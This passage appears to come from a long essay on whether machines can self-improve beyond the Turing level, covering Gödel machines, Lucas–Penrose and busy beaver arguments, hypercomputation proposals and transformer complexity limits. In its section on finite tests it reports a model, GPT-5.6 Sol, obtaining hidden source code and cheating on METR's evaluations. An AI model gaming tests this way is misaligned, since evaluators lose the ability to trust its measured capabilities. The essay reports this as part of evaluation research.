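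The process covered by the theorem has to include the choice of problem-solver. For any single halting question, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer. Someone who could always pick the right program would have solved the halting problem, even though both programs are trivial. If the agent makes the choice by computing with access to A, the simulator can make the same choice, and the theorem applies.

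Lu uses a growing table to show how much improvement the theorem allows. The agent can work on any problem that a program can solve slowly, such as deciding whether a whole number is prime. At stage t, it works out the answers for every number from 0 to t and stores them in a table. It then looks up the answer for any number in the table and uses its slow method for larger ones. After a million stages, it can answer at once for every number up to a million. The range keeps growing as long as the agent has memory, but the agent never leaves its tier.

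Few people would call the agent more intelligent for having a longer table, which adds nothing to its understanding of primes. Yet the table never has to stop growing, as it eventually would if staying in one tier limited practical gains. Lu writes that a fixed tier "places no quantitative upper bound on practical improvement". How fast an agent improves, and what resources that takes, are separate questions that need evidence about the particular agent.

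An agent's independence also does not show whether its tier has changed. An agent that designs all its own successors without human help may remain in one tier forever. A program that only passes questions to an oracle would move up a tier if someone connected it to a stronger oracle, even if its code stayed the same.

### An experiment with self-revision

Lu also tested whether a program could improve by revising the order of its questions. The program again had to find a hidden rule about strings, this time of 8 or 12 digits. With 12 digits, every program asked exactly 12 questions and reached a perfect solution, but the programs differed in how useful they were along the way.

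Lu measured this by *coverage*, the chance that the information a program already has determines the answer for the next string it receives. About nine times in ten, the next string came from a common group of 64 out of 4,096 possible strings, so a program that queried this group first could reach high coverage early. The test had six rounds, and the common group changed without warning after the third.

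The *frozen* program kept the order of questions it had learned before the test. The *revised* program started with the same order but tried 64 small changes in each round, such as swapping two questions, and kept a change if it raised coverage on a sample of recent strings. The *greedy* program started from scratch each round, repeatedly choosing the question that would settle the most strings in the current sample.

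| Program, 12-digit strings | Average coverage after the change | Time per round |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | .0941 | not compared |
| Revised | .4973 | 4.67 milliseconds |
| Greedy | .5322 | 0.50 milliseconds |

Revising the questions clearly helped more than leaving them alone. Restarting the same search in each round gave slightly lower coverage (.4548), so building on earlier revisions also helped a little. But the greedy program did better than either and took about a ninth of the time. It reached the highest coverage mathematically possible at every stage, so no amount of self-revision could have beaten it.

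Lu concludes that the test gives no reason to prefer self-revision to a good conventional method. It also provides little evidence about AI agents working on real tasks, since it used small symbolic programs and a teacher that never made mistakes. Nor did it test an improver that improves itself. The revised program changed its list of questions, but the rule for trying and accepting changes stayed the same.

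The program sometimes accepted changes that weren't improvements. Before the common group changed, the revised and frozen programs had the same true coverage, even though the revised one had kept changes that scored better on its samples. Those changes scored better only because of which strings happened to be in the samples.

### The Gödel machine

A program could avoid such accidents by requiring proof before it changes itself. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program of this kind that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides which rewrites to make. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose theorems rely on statements that refer to themselves.

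The machine starts with two programs. One of them, the *solver*, deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other, the *proof searcher*, looks for useful rewrites. The machine also has a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, the cost of each operation, whatever its designers know about the environment, and the goal. The goal is typically to maximise the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life:

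u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env].

Here s is the machine's current state, Env is the state of its environment, r(t) is the reward at time t, and T is the end of its life. The machine then works as follows:

1. The solver carries on with its task while the proof searcher runs alongside it.
2. The proof searcher tries out short programs that write proofs. Each one can also propose a rewrite, which is itself a program.
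3. A proof can grow only by adding an axiom or a step that follows from earlier lines, so it never contains a false step unless the axioms are wrong.
4. After adding a line, the machine can check whether it has proved that making the proposed rewrite now would lead to a higher u than leaving the code as it is.
5. If so, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace the solver, the proof searcher or both.
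6. The new code takes over, and if it still contains a proof searcher, the search continues.

Schmidhuber shows that the machine wouldn't simply accept the first small improvement it found and miss a better one. Before rewriting its code, it must prove that doing so now is better than leaving the code as it is and letting the current searcher keep looking for other rewrites. He calls such a rewrite globally optimal, though only relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

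Suppose a Gödel machine plans delivery routes by trying every order of the cities, and its axioms include the assumption that it will receive many more 20-city problems. It could switch to the Held–Karp method if it proved that the method always finds the shortest tour, that it takes fewer steps, and that the time saved would outweigh the time spent switching. A proof searcher could in principle prove all three claims, since they follow from facts about the two programs.

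Suppose an even faster method usually finds a nearly shortest tour on real road maps but does badly on some artificial ones. Whether it would help depends on which maps the machine will receive. If the axioms don't include enough information about those maps, the machine can't prove that the method is worth adopting, so it will never use it, even if the method would have worked well every day.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that, because of Gödel's theorem, even a machine with unlimited computing power must ignore improvements whose benefit it can't prove. Someone could construct an environment in which the machine never proves that any rewrite is useful. A real machine would miss more improvements, because it would run out of time or memory before finding many of the proofs that exist.

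He thinks these limits shouldn't worry us, because if no proof of a change's benefit exists, humans can't do much either. But this seems to overlook that engineers regularly adopt changes because they did well in tests, without proof that they will help. AlphaZero also updated its network without such proof.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later design, works more like the engineers. It rewrites its own code, keeps an archive of past versions, and judges them by their benchmark scores. It can therefore use improvements that nobody could prove in advance, though some of those it keeps may be artifacts of the test. Lu applies the same theorem to both machines, concluding that neither will leave its tier as long as its searching, testing and rewriting are computations with access to the same resources.

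## Whether brains or machines can compute beyond the Turing level

Chalmers's comparison of mice with Einstein holds whichever tier people belong to. The rest of his disagreement with Bringsjord depends on whether anything operates at M3. Brains might. If they don't, some other physical process might, and an M2 machine could perhaps build a device that uses it.

### Gödel's theorem and the ideal mathematician

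The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that minds aren't machines, and Penrose developed the argument in two later books. It concerns claims of the form "this program never stops". Let H be an ideal mathematician. The version in Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism*, an essay that opposes computational theories of mind, runs roughly as follows:

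1. Suppose that a Turing machine M produces exactly the claims of this form that H can prove.
2. By Gödel's theorem, if M never produces a false claim, there is a true claim G of the same form that M never produces.
3. H can recognise that M never produces a false claim.
4. H can also follow Gödel's proof, so H can accept G.
5. H therefore accepts a truth that M never produces, which contradicts line 1.
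6. M could have been any Turing machine, so no Turing machine matches H.

A short program shows why line 2 is true. Let R be a program that reads everything M produces and stops if it finds the claim "R never stops". If M ever produces that claim, R stops and the claim is false. So if M produces no false claims, it never produces this one, and R runs forever. "R never stops" is then the true claim G.

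The weak point is line 3. It requires H to know that H's own mathematical ability never leads to a false claim, because M has exactly the same ability by line 1. People have been wrong about this. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on axioms that seemed evident to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction. Without line 3, H knows only that if M is reliable then G is true, and M can prove that too.

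Penrose replies that mathematicians' errors are correctable, so we can set them aside and consider what people would accept after reflection. But line 3 requires H to know that reflection would remove every error, which is a much stronger assumption than that it would remove many of them. Against Professional Philosophy accepts that the argument depends on strong assumptions about what an ideal mathematician can know, and that a mechanist can reject them.

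A mechanist can also say that people are Turing machines who don't know which machine they are. If they were shown the complete program for their own reasoning, they might not recognise it, or might be unable to tell whether it was reliable. Reinhardt's result about Alexander's agents is consistent with this view, since those agents can't know both their own code and their own truthfulness. In 1951, Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve.

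Lucas can correctly point out that if a mechanist strengthens machine M by adding its Gödel sentence G, the stronger machine has a new Gödel sentence. But a machine can keep adding such sentences, as in Turing's sequence of theories. To surpass every machine that does this, people would need a reliable way to continue the sequence where no program can, and Lucas's argument doesn't provide one.

### What mathematicians do with infinity

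Bringsjord and Zenzen argued in *Superminds* that people carry out *hypercomputation*, another word for computing at M3. Bringsjord (2009) summarized the evidence in *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation*. Mathematicians have invented machines beyond the Turing level and proved theorems about them, using notations that the languages of ordinary Turing machines can't directly express. He takes this as a sign that the mathematicians themselves exceed that level.

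A person can reason about a machine without being able to do what it does, though. Turing described oracles in a few sentences, but he could not answer the questions an oracle could.

Bringsjord counts the trial-and-error machines that E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam described in 1965 among the first hypercomputing machines. Such a machine gives an answer that it may later change. Asked whether a program stops, it answers "no", runs the program, and switches to "yes" if the program stops. For every program, it eventually settles on the right answer.

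Any laptop with enough memory can do this too, but it can't determine when an answer is final. Lu proves a general version of this limit, showing that if a computable rule could always pick a moment when the provisional answer was correct, an ordinary program could have answered the question without trial and error. So if people exceed the Turing level only in the way that trial-and-error machines do, laptops with enough memory exceed it in the same way.

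Bringsjord also cited machines' failures as evidence. Descartes predicted that no machine would ever use language as people do or act sensibly in every situation, and in 2009 Bringsjord wrote that this prediction still held. The part about language looks much weaker now. Even in 2009, the failures could be explained equally well by nobody having found the right program.

Another argument, from Bringsjord and Konstantine Arkoudas's *The modal argument for hypercomputing minds* (2004), is that people can't be Turing machines because they have a possible ability that Turing machines lack. No Turing machine could possibly solve the halting problem, but we can imagine a person solving it by performing infinitely many steps in a finite time. However, we can also imagine a laptop doing this, and the argument would then show that laptops aren't Turing machines either. If possibility means only that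 mathematics doesn't rule something out, the argument doesn't establish what people can compute in the actual world.

### The busy beaver argument

Bringsjord's most precise argument uses a function that the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. Its definition covers all Turing machines with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, that start on a tape of zeros. Some of these machines never stop. Among those that do, S(n) is the largest number of steps any machine takes, and Σ(n) is the largest number of 1s any machine leaves on the tape. People call both S and Σ the *busy beaver function*.

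S(n) and Σ(n) have definite values for every n, because there are only finitely many n-state machines. But no program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could run any n-state machine for S(n) steps and know that it would never stop if it was still running. That would solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape, which is as hard as the full problem. No program can compute Σ(n) for every n either.

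| States | Longest run that stops, S(n) | Most 1s, Σ(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 21 | 6 |
| 4 | 107 | 13 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | 4,098 |
| 6 | unknown | unknown |

Bringsjord and seven colleagues used Σ in *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds* (2006) to make an argument they intended to be "formidable, not conclusive". They started from Gödel's objection to Turing's assumption that a mind can have only finitely many distinguishable states. Gödel said the number might grow towards infinity as the mind developed.

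Hertel (2020), in *Hypercomputing Minds*, reduces their argument to two statements that can't both be true. One is the computational theory of mind, in the form that every person p is a Turing machine m whose complexity is at most some number k:

∀p ∃m (p = m and cpl(m) ≤ k).

The other is an assumption about progress: if the human mind can compute Σ(n), it can eventually compute Σ(n+1).

People can compute Σ(1) by checking the one-state machines, which takes a few minutes. By the assumption about progress, they can eventually compute Σ(2), then Σ(3), and so on for every n. If a person were a Turing machine, that machine's fixed program would then compute Σ for every n, which no program can do.

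The argument depends entirely on the assumption about progress, which is a strong one. In February 2026, *TMBR* (2026), the bbchallenge wiki's monthly newsletter, reported two new Turing machines by a contributor called Legion. Neither machine ever stops, but the axioms of ordinary arithmetic can't settle this for the 372-state machine, and the standard axioms of set theory can't settle it for the 493-state one, even with an extra axiom about extremely large infinite sets.

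These axioms therefore can't establish the value of S(493) either. If they could, we could prove that the 493-state machine never halts by running it for that many steps and seeing that it was still going. To find S(493), mathematicians would need stronger axioms and a good reason to believe them, and they would keep needing stronger ones as n grew. Assuming that people can always find the right axioms already means assuming that people can do something no program can, which is very close to the conclusion the assumption is meant to support.

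### The five-state proof and the six-state search

The assumption about progress implied that people who knew Σ(4) by the early 1980s would eventually find Σ(5), and they did. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps before halting. In 2024, a group of mostly amateur researchers called the bbchallenge Collaboration proved that no five-state machine beats it.

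In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) explain how they proved the value. There are about 63 trillion ways to fill in the table of a five-state machine, but most differ only in how they label their states or in instructions they never use. Removing these duplicates left 181,385,789 machines, and the proof establishes whether each one stops. Coq, a program that checks formal proofs line by line, verified the whole argument. This was the first new busy beaver value in over 40 years, and the first with a formal proof.

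Hertel had made partial progress on the same problem, which he called a tiny step towards validating Bringsjord's argument. Standard methods left 1,676,482 five-state machines undecided. He encoded each machine's tape as a pair of whole numbers, looked for patterns in how the numbers changed, and used automated proofs by induction to show that 1,468,620 of them never stop.

But an ordinary program carried out those proofs by induction, and ordinary programs did most of the case-by-case work in the 2024 proof. If settling Σ(5) takes a power beyond M2, it is hard to see where people used it. A program can also contain a list of the five known values, or of the first fifty if they were known, because any finite list is computable. So no record of past successes can show that people have a power beyond M2.

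The six-state case doesn't decide the matter either. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that a single contributor set two new records for it in June 2025, nine days apart. A tower of tens is 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10 and so on, and its height is the number of tens in it. The longer of the two runs takes more steps than a tower whose height equals a second tower, whose height equals a third tower of about eight tens. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page lists 608 essentially different six-state machines that nobody had formally settled by 30 October 2026.

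Antihydra, which volunteers identified in June 2024, is one of the hardest. It works through the sequence 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on, where each number is one and a half times the last, rounded down. It stops if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, it will almost certainly never stop. But nobody knows how to prove this, and the question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a simple problem about whole numbers that has been unsolved since the 1930s.

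Bringsjord can say that people will *eventually* settle Antihydra even if it stays open for a thousand years, since his assumption sets no deadline. A mechanist can accept a proof next year by saying that a Turing-level brain or computer found it. Volunteers already use AI more on the six-state machines than they did on the five-state ones, both to find solutions and to formalise them. The record favours neither side, so it doesn't support the claim that people are at M3.

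### The case that cognition is computable

Michael Anissimov, a writer on the future of technology, answered Bringsjord in a comment that accompanied the 2012 chapter on fideism. He appealed to Occam's razor and to decades of work in cognitive science, which treats the mind as a collection of routines that work like fuzzy algorithms. Under the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can run any algorithm, so he concluded that one could be intelligent. He saw the opposite view as another case of people believing they are exceptional, as when they thought humans were separate from the animal kingdom.

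The Church–Turing thesis can't support this argument by itself, because it covers only methods that a person could follow mechanically with pencil and paper, and Bringsjord disputes that all thinking consists of such methods. The argument also needs evidence from cognitive science, where computational models have explained a good deal about how people perceive and learn. These models haven't explained everything, so a critic can always claim that super-Turing computation occurs in what they leave unexplained.

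William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, makes a more careful claim in *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), his half of a proposed debate book with Bringsjord. He argues that because computability is a mathematical notion, only a mathematical or logical argument could prove that some part of cognition isn't computable. Mathematicians accept such a proof for the halting problem, but no argument about cognition has won similar acceptance. Rapaport therefore sees no logical reason to think that AI won't eventually match human intelligence.

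This puts the burden of proof on Bringsjord, but it doesn't establish that people are at M2, and Rapaport doesn't claim it does. He also distinguishes practical obstacles from logical ones. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody can model the human brain accurately enough to reproduce its intelligence. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), Rapaport replies that they show only that this is impractical with current mathematics. A brain could be too complicated for anyone to model and still be at M2.

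Human brains may even fall below the Turing level. The philosopher Eric Steinhart writes in *Supermachines and Superminds* that all known organisms, including humans, are likely to be finite state machines. A brain has limited memory, as a laptop does, so a person counts as Turing-level only if we allow them unlimited paper. This is not proof, but the arguments that people are at M3 each rely on a premise at least as doubtful as the conclusion.

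### What physics would have to allow

Even if brains are at M2, other physical systems might be able to go beyond the Turing level. Researchers have proposed several, and each would need a different kind of infinity.

*Infinitely Complex Machines* (Steinhart, 2007) describes an *accelerating* Turing machine, which performs each step twice as fast as the one before. If the first step takes a second, the next takes half a second and the one after that a quarter, so the machine would complete infinitely many steps within two seconds. It would be a physical version of the infinite-time Turing machine and could settle halting questions in the same way.

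The speeds soon become impossible. The 61st step would have to finish in less than a billionth of a billionth of a second, in which time light travels about the width of an atom. At each step a signal has to travel between parts of the machine, so the machine would have to keep shrinking, far below the size of anything engineers know how to build with.

Relativity suggests a way to avoid the extreme speeds, because time can pass at different rates for different observers. Gábor Etesi and István Németi published a design of this kind in 2002:

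1. An ordinary computer stays outside a large rotating black hole and runs the program in question.
2. A traveller falls into the black hole.
3. If the program ever stops, the computer sends the traveller a signal.
4. In the idealised equations for such a black hole, the computer's entire endless future fits into a finite part of the traveller's life.
5. If no signal has arrived by a certain moment, the traveller knows that the program never stops.

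This computer doesn't have to be fast, but it has to run for ever, with unlimited memory and energy. The black hole must also last for ever, and its interior must match the idealised equations. Many physicists doubt that it would, because radiation falling in would build up enormous energy there. The traveller has to survive and recognise a signal that may arrive at a very high frequency. The traveller also can't share the answer with the people outside, because nothing sent from inside the black hole can reach them.

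A different proposal uses unlimited precision. In 1994, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that a neural network could exceed the Turing level if its connection strengths were exact real numbers with infinitely many digits. An engineer could set one strength so that its nth binary digit records whether the nth program stops. But a quantity known to 18 decimal places, about the precision of the best atomic clocks, holds only about 60 binary digits. Somebody would also have to know the answers before setting the strength, and Wiedermann's machines have the same difficulty with advice.

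Quantum computers don't go beyond the Turing level. An ordinary program can simulate one to any accuracy by storing a number for every combination of values its components, called qubits, can take. Fifty qubits need about 10¹⁵ numbers, and each extra qubit doubles the total, so the simulation quickly becomes impractical. This affects how long a problem takes to solve, but not which problems can be solved. Bringsjord agrees that standard quantum computers compute exactly what Turing machines do, and leaves open whether some more exotic form might compute more.

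### Three meanings of "create"

Suppose that physics does allow a machine at M3. Whether an M2 system could create one then depends on what we mean by "create".

Sometimes it means producing the answers. An M2 system can't do this for the halting problem, and neither can any program it writes. This is the sense in which Bringsjord's theorem holds.

It can also mean printing a design. A design for a machine with a halting oracle is easy to print, because the program only has to pass each question to the oracle and repeat the answer. But the design is useless without the oracle.

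The third meaning is assembling a working device from whatever nature provides. Chalmers uses this meaning in his reply about robot arms. The theorem doesn't apply to this meaning, because a noncomputational process in nature would do the part that no program can do.

We can test the general principle that no machine can create one from a higher tier on finite automata, which are in a lower tier than Turing machines. One known universal Turing machine has only 15 states and two symbols, so its table of instructions has at most 30 entries. A finite automaton with a few hundred states, one for each character in the table, could print the whole table, which is a complete description of a machine from a higher tier.

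The finite automaton couldn't run this description because it would run out of memory, so the M2 theorem doesn't carry over to the lower step. Program E works because an ordinary program can run any other ordinary program, including ones it has just written, but finite automata can't run arbitrary Turing machines.

It is also easy to turn a finite automaton into a Turing machine. The part of a Turing machine that follows the instructions is a finite automaton, and it lacks only a tape. A robot with a fixed program could make paper and use it as a tape, and how close it came to the Turing level would depend on how much paper it could make.

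This supports Chalmers, since a machine can reach a higher tier when something is added from outside, such as blank paper. It doesn't show that the next step, adding a halting oracle, is possible. Paper exists and doesn't need to contain any answers, but a halting oracle would have to supply infinitely many, and we don't know whether anything in nature can do that.

### What an outside resource can add

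Lu makes the role of the outside resource exact. Let A be everything the system could already consult, E the new resource, and A ⊕ E the two together. If the system as a whole decides the questions in a set D, and carries out every step by computing with access to A and E, then

D ≤ᴛ A ⊕ E.

No matter how ingenious the system is or how often it rewrites itself, it never gets beyond what the two resources contain. If A was already enough to compute everything in E, the system stays in the same tier. So if an M2 robot set up the black hole experiment, the robot's designs and commands would all be computable, and the extra power would come from the structure of spacetime.

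The result also applies to finite output from a more powerful machine. Suppose the traveller could return with a book of a billion correct answers to halting questions. A computer given the book would still be at M2, because no fixed finite object can raise a machine's tier, however it was made. To stay at M3, a system has to stay connected to whatever supplies new answers.

People can copy today's AI systems from one computer to another, but an M3 successor would lose its extra power if someone copied its software onto ordinary hardware. To keep that power, each copy would need its own device or a connection to the original one.

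A system can be uncomputable even if every part of it is computable. An infinite collection of simple parts can hold uncomputable information in the way the parts are arranged, as Wiedermann's series of automata does.

To move up a tier, a machine must also keep its old abilities. A machine that could solve one uncomputable problem but could no longer solve some computable ones would not rank above its predecessor.

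### How anyone could check

Suppose a company sells a box that it claims answers every halting question correctly. A buyer could first test it on programs whose behaviour mathematicians have already settled. For other programs, the buyer could check an answer of "halts" by running the program and waiting, though a program like the six-state record holder would never finish in practice. Waiting can't confirm an answer of "runs for ever".

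A better test is for the buyer to write a program that goes through every possible proof and stops if it finds one for a famous conjecture. If the box outputs that this program stops, a proof exists. The buyer can then use the box to check whether there is a proof that begins with "a", or with "b", and so on, recover the proof letter by letter, and confirm it with an ordinary proof checker. With a genuine halting oracle, we could find every proof that exists this way.

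But an M2 machine that was very good at finding proofs could pass the same test. For any finite list of questions, some ordinary program gives all the right answers, even if it just stores them. For the same reason, Lu argues, a good score on a finite benchmark can't by itself show that an AI service is correct on every possible input. If one M2 machine fails at a task, that doesn't show the task is beyond M2 either, since another program might succeed.

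The best evidence would be a physical theory that explained how the box worked and had passed many independent tests. Even then, experiments test a theory only to finite precision and over a finite time, while the claim that the box never errs covers infinitely many questions. We could therefore have good reason to trust the box without having a proof like the one for the halting theorem.

The same limits apply to brains. Nobody can show whether people are at M2 or M3 by listing the problems they have and haven't solved.

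### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers doesn't need to know which tier people are in. His replies to Bringsjord fit together as a dilemma:

1. People are either at M2 or at M3.
2. If they are at M2, the whole range from mice to Einstein fits inside M2, and there is no reason to think that AI+ or AI++ would need M3.
3. If they are at M3 and are natural systems, some noncomputational process in nature supports their intelligence.
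4. If nature contains such a process, there is no obvious reason why engineers couldn't use it in an artificial system.
5. Either way, the difference between M2 and M3 gives no reason to think that AI can't reach or pass human level.

Line 4 is only the claim that Bringsjord hasn't identified an obstacle. People might fail to understand the process for a very long time, or it might work only in living tissue. Chalmers predicts AI within centuries, so a long enough delay would matter to his argument. But the delay would be a practical problem, and we can't determine its length from computability theory.

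Bringsjord replies with the premise that people can build AI only with M2 resources, but human reproduction casts doubt on this. If human brains are natural systems at M3, then every pregnancy produces an M3 system from food and a finite genome, without anybody designing it. A laboratory might therefore learn to grow the relevant tissue and connect it to a computer. Bringsjord could say that this wouldn't count as AI, because he uses the term for programs on ordinary computers. Chalmers's argument doesn't restrict AI in that way, so the two of them would then be predicting different things.

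Bringsjord's best answer is to reject the assumption in line 3 that people are natural systems. He has argued elsewhere that the hypercomputational power of human thought shows Descartes was right that people aren't physical. If that power belongs to a non-physical mind, engineers can't find it by studying the brain, and an M2 machine can't assemble it out of matter. This would answer the dilemma, but only if people surpass every Turing machine and do so by non-physical means. The first claim still rests on the Gödelian and busy beaver arguments.

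## What recent AI systems show about capability and type

The tier of today's AI systems is easier to determine than the tier of human brains. It depends only on which calculations a system carries out, and engineers know these exactly, even though they can't yet explain what most of the parts inside a large AI model do. A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a text. The procedure uses simple arithmetic to calculate a probability for each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. A Turing machine could carry out all of these steps, so the system is at most Turing-level.

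Models often pick tokens partly at random, but this doesn't make them a more powerful type of machine. Suppose a machine that tosses coins answers every question in some set of yes-or-no questions correctly more than half the time. An ordinary program could work through the possible sequences of tosses and give the answer that comes up in more than half of them, without tossing any coins.

Search engines and other tools that a model uses are usually ordinary programs too. If Bringsjord is right that people are at M3, a chatbot could exceed M2 by passing questions to its users, but the extra power would come from them. Every gain in AI so far has therefore taken place within one tier.

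### How large the gains have been

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times human experts on a set of software tasks and then tests AI on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which the system should succeed half the time. METR (2026) put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. That is more than 270 times the horizon of GPT-4, which came out about three years earlier.

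Recent time horizon estimates are rough. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or more. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a consistent error in the human times could plausibly make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

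The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is also a low standard. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses an 80 percent standard, which gives Mythos Preview a horizon of about four hours. For the tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google actually give their models, he puts the 80 percent horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after some adjustments of his own, and nine minutes for Google. Success on real work is rising too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46 percent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March.

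Scores in mathematics have risen similarly. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems. The best score was about 5 percent when Tier 4 came out in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The later score is on a corrected set of problems, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

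### What a finite test can show

We can't tell a system's tier from any of these scores. A lookup table, which is a program that only stores the right answers, would get a perfect score, and a finite automaton can work as a lookup table. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that a machine is Turing-level. We know the tier of these systems from how engineers built them.

Cheating can make a real system behave a little like a lookup table. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model obtained hidden source code that gave the expected answer to one task. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The Decoder reports that Sol's estimated time horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the cheating, and that METR doesn't trust any of these values.

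Even a high score earned honestly doesn't guarantee correct answers everywhere. Lu tested when a program learning a hidden rule could safely stop asking its teacher. In one version, about 99 percent of the strings came from a small common group and the rest came from the full range. A statistical check that tolerated 2 percent error let the program stop in 91 percent of 600 trials, and the programs that stopped were wrong on only about 0.3 percent of strings on average. A stricter check, which required proof that the program would be right about every possible string, let it stop in only 5 percent of trials, because the rare strings needed to identify the rule hadn't appeared.

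The scores aren't evidence of AI++ either, because most of these tests use tasks that skilled people can do. METR's newest tasks also include some on which machines still do worse than people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's update, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

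### Whether any of this is more than speed

Bringsjord would probably answer that these systems don't compute any new kind of function. A Turing machine with the right program and enough tape could do every task on these tests. He and his co-authors have already said that doing such tasks faster wouldn't impress them.

He is right about the functions, but speed is a poor description of what has changed. A faster chip would make GPT-4 answer sooner, but not more accurately. The change is clearer in ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games without instructions, in which players have to discover the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the number of moves Astra needed with the number needed by about 500 members of the public. On 96 percent of levels, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person who finished the level. On average, it needed about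 half as many.

Even if Astra only does more calculation between moves, as Bringsjord could say, it gets more information out of each move, which is a large part of what people mean by learning quickly. ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more moves than people even when they could solve the games, and it reports that brute-force methods still do.

Mathematics is a harder case for Bringsjord, because it is his main example of thinking that no algorithm captures. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open since the 1970s. If the proof is correct, an M2 machine found it, so a person finding a proof of this sort isn't evidence that people exceed M2. People might still be at M3, because the result doesn't show that M2 machines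 can find every proof people can.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

M2 covers everything from a pocket calculator's software to Astra, so computer scientists need finer rankings to compare AI systems. One ranking is based on how much of a computation can happen in parallel.

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a step called *attention* mixes a weighted average of the other tokens' lists into each token's list, and a small network then adjusts the result. A chip can process all the tokens in a layer at the same time. But a text of a million tokens goes through the same number of layers as a text of ten, so the number of sequential steps doesn't grow with the problem.

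The class TC⁰ describes this sort of computation. Its circuits are made of AND, OR, NOT and *majority* gates, where a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1. A problem is in TC⁰ if there are fixed numbers d and k such that, for every large enough n, a circuit with at most d layers and nᵏ gates solves it for inputs of length n. A single simple program must also be able to write out all these circuits. Otherwise the circuits could contain uncomputable answers, like the advice that Wiedermann's machines need.

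In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve any problem outside TC⁰ in one pass. They assumed it stores each number with roughly log n bits, where n is the length of the text. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, and many real models use 16 bits or fewer. An attention step mainly adds up n short numbers, which a TC⁰ circuit can do in a fixed number of layers. A fixed number of attention steps therefore also needs only a fixed number of circuit layers. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about transformers that don't write out their reasoning put them inside TC⁰.

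TC⁰ circuits can multiply, sort, and check whether brackets balance, which no finite automaton can do for formulas of every length. But they probably can't track the order of five different cups in a row through any number of swaps. A finite automaton can do this with 120 states, one for each possible order. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that if TC⁰ circuits could do it too, TC⁰ would equal a class called NC¹, which most complexity theorists think is larger. So a transformer may do worse than a small finite automaton on some tasks, even if it outperforms every finite automaton on others.

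The halting theorem proves that M2 is smaller than M3, but nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, or even smaller than P, the class of problems that some program can solve in at most nᵏ steps for a fixed k.

Some stricter limits don't rely on an unproved assumption. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2020 theorem by Michael Hahn about transformers with *hard* attention, in which each attention step reads only the highest-scoring token instead of averaging over tokens. These transformers can't tell whether an arbitrarily long string has an odd number of 1s, though a two-state automaton can.

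### Reasoning in writing

A model can get around the limit on a single pass by writing down its intermediate results, which are called a *chain of thought*. In the cup puzzle, it writes the new order after each swap, so the next pass only has to read that order and the next swap. A thousand swaps then take a thousand short passes in sequence, with the same number of layers.

Writing out the working also makes a practical difference. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* cites a 2021 experiment with school mathematics problems. A model with 6 billion weights got 20.6 percent right when researchers trained it to write out its working, and 5.2 percent when they trained it to give only the answer.

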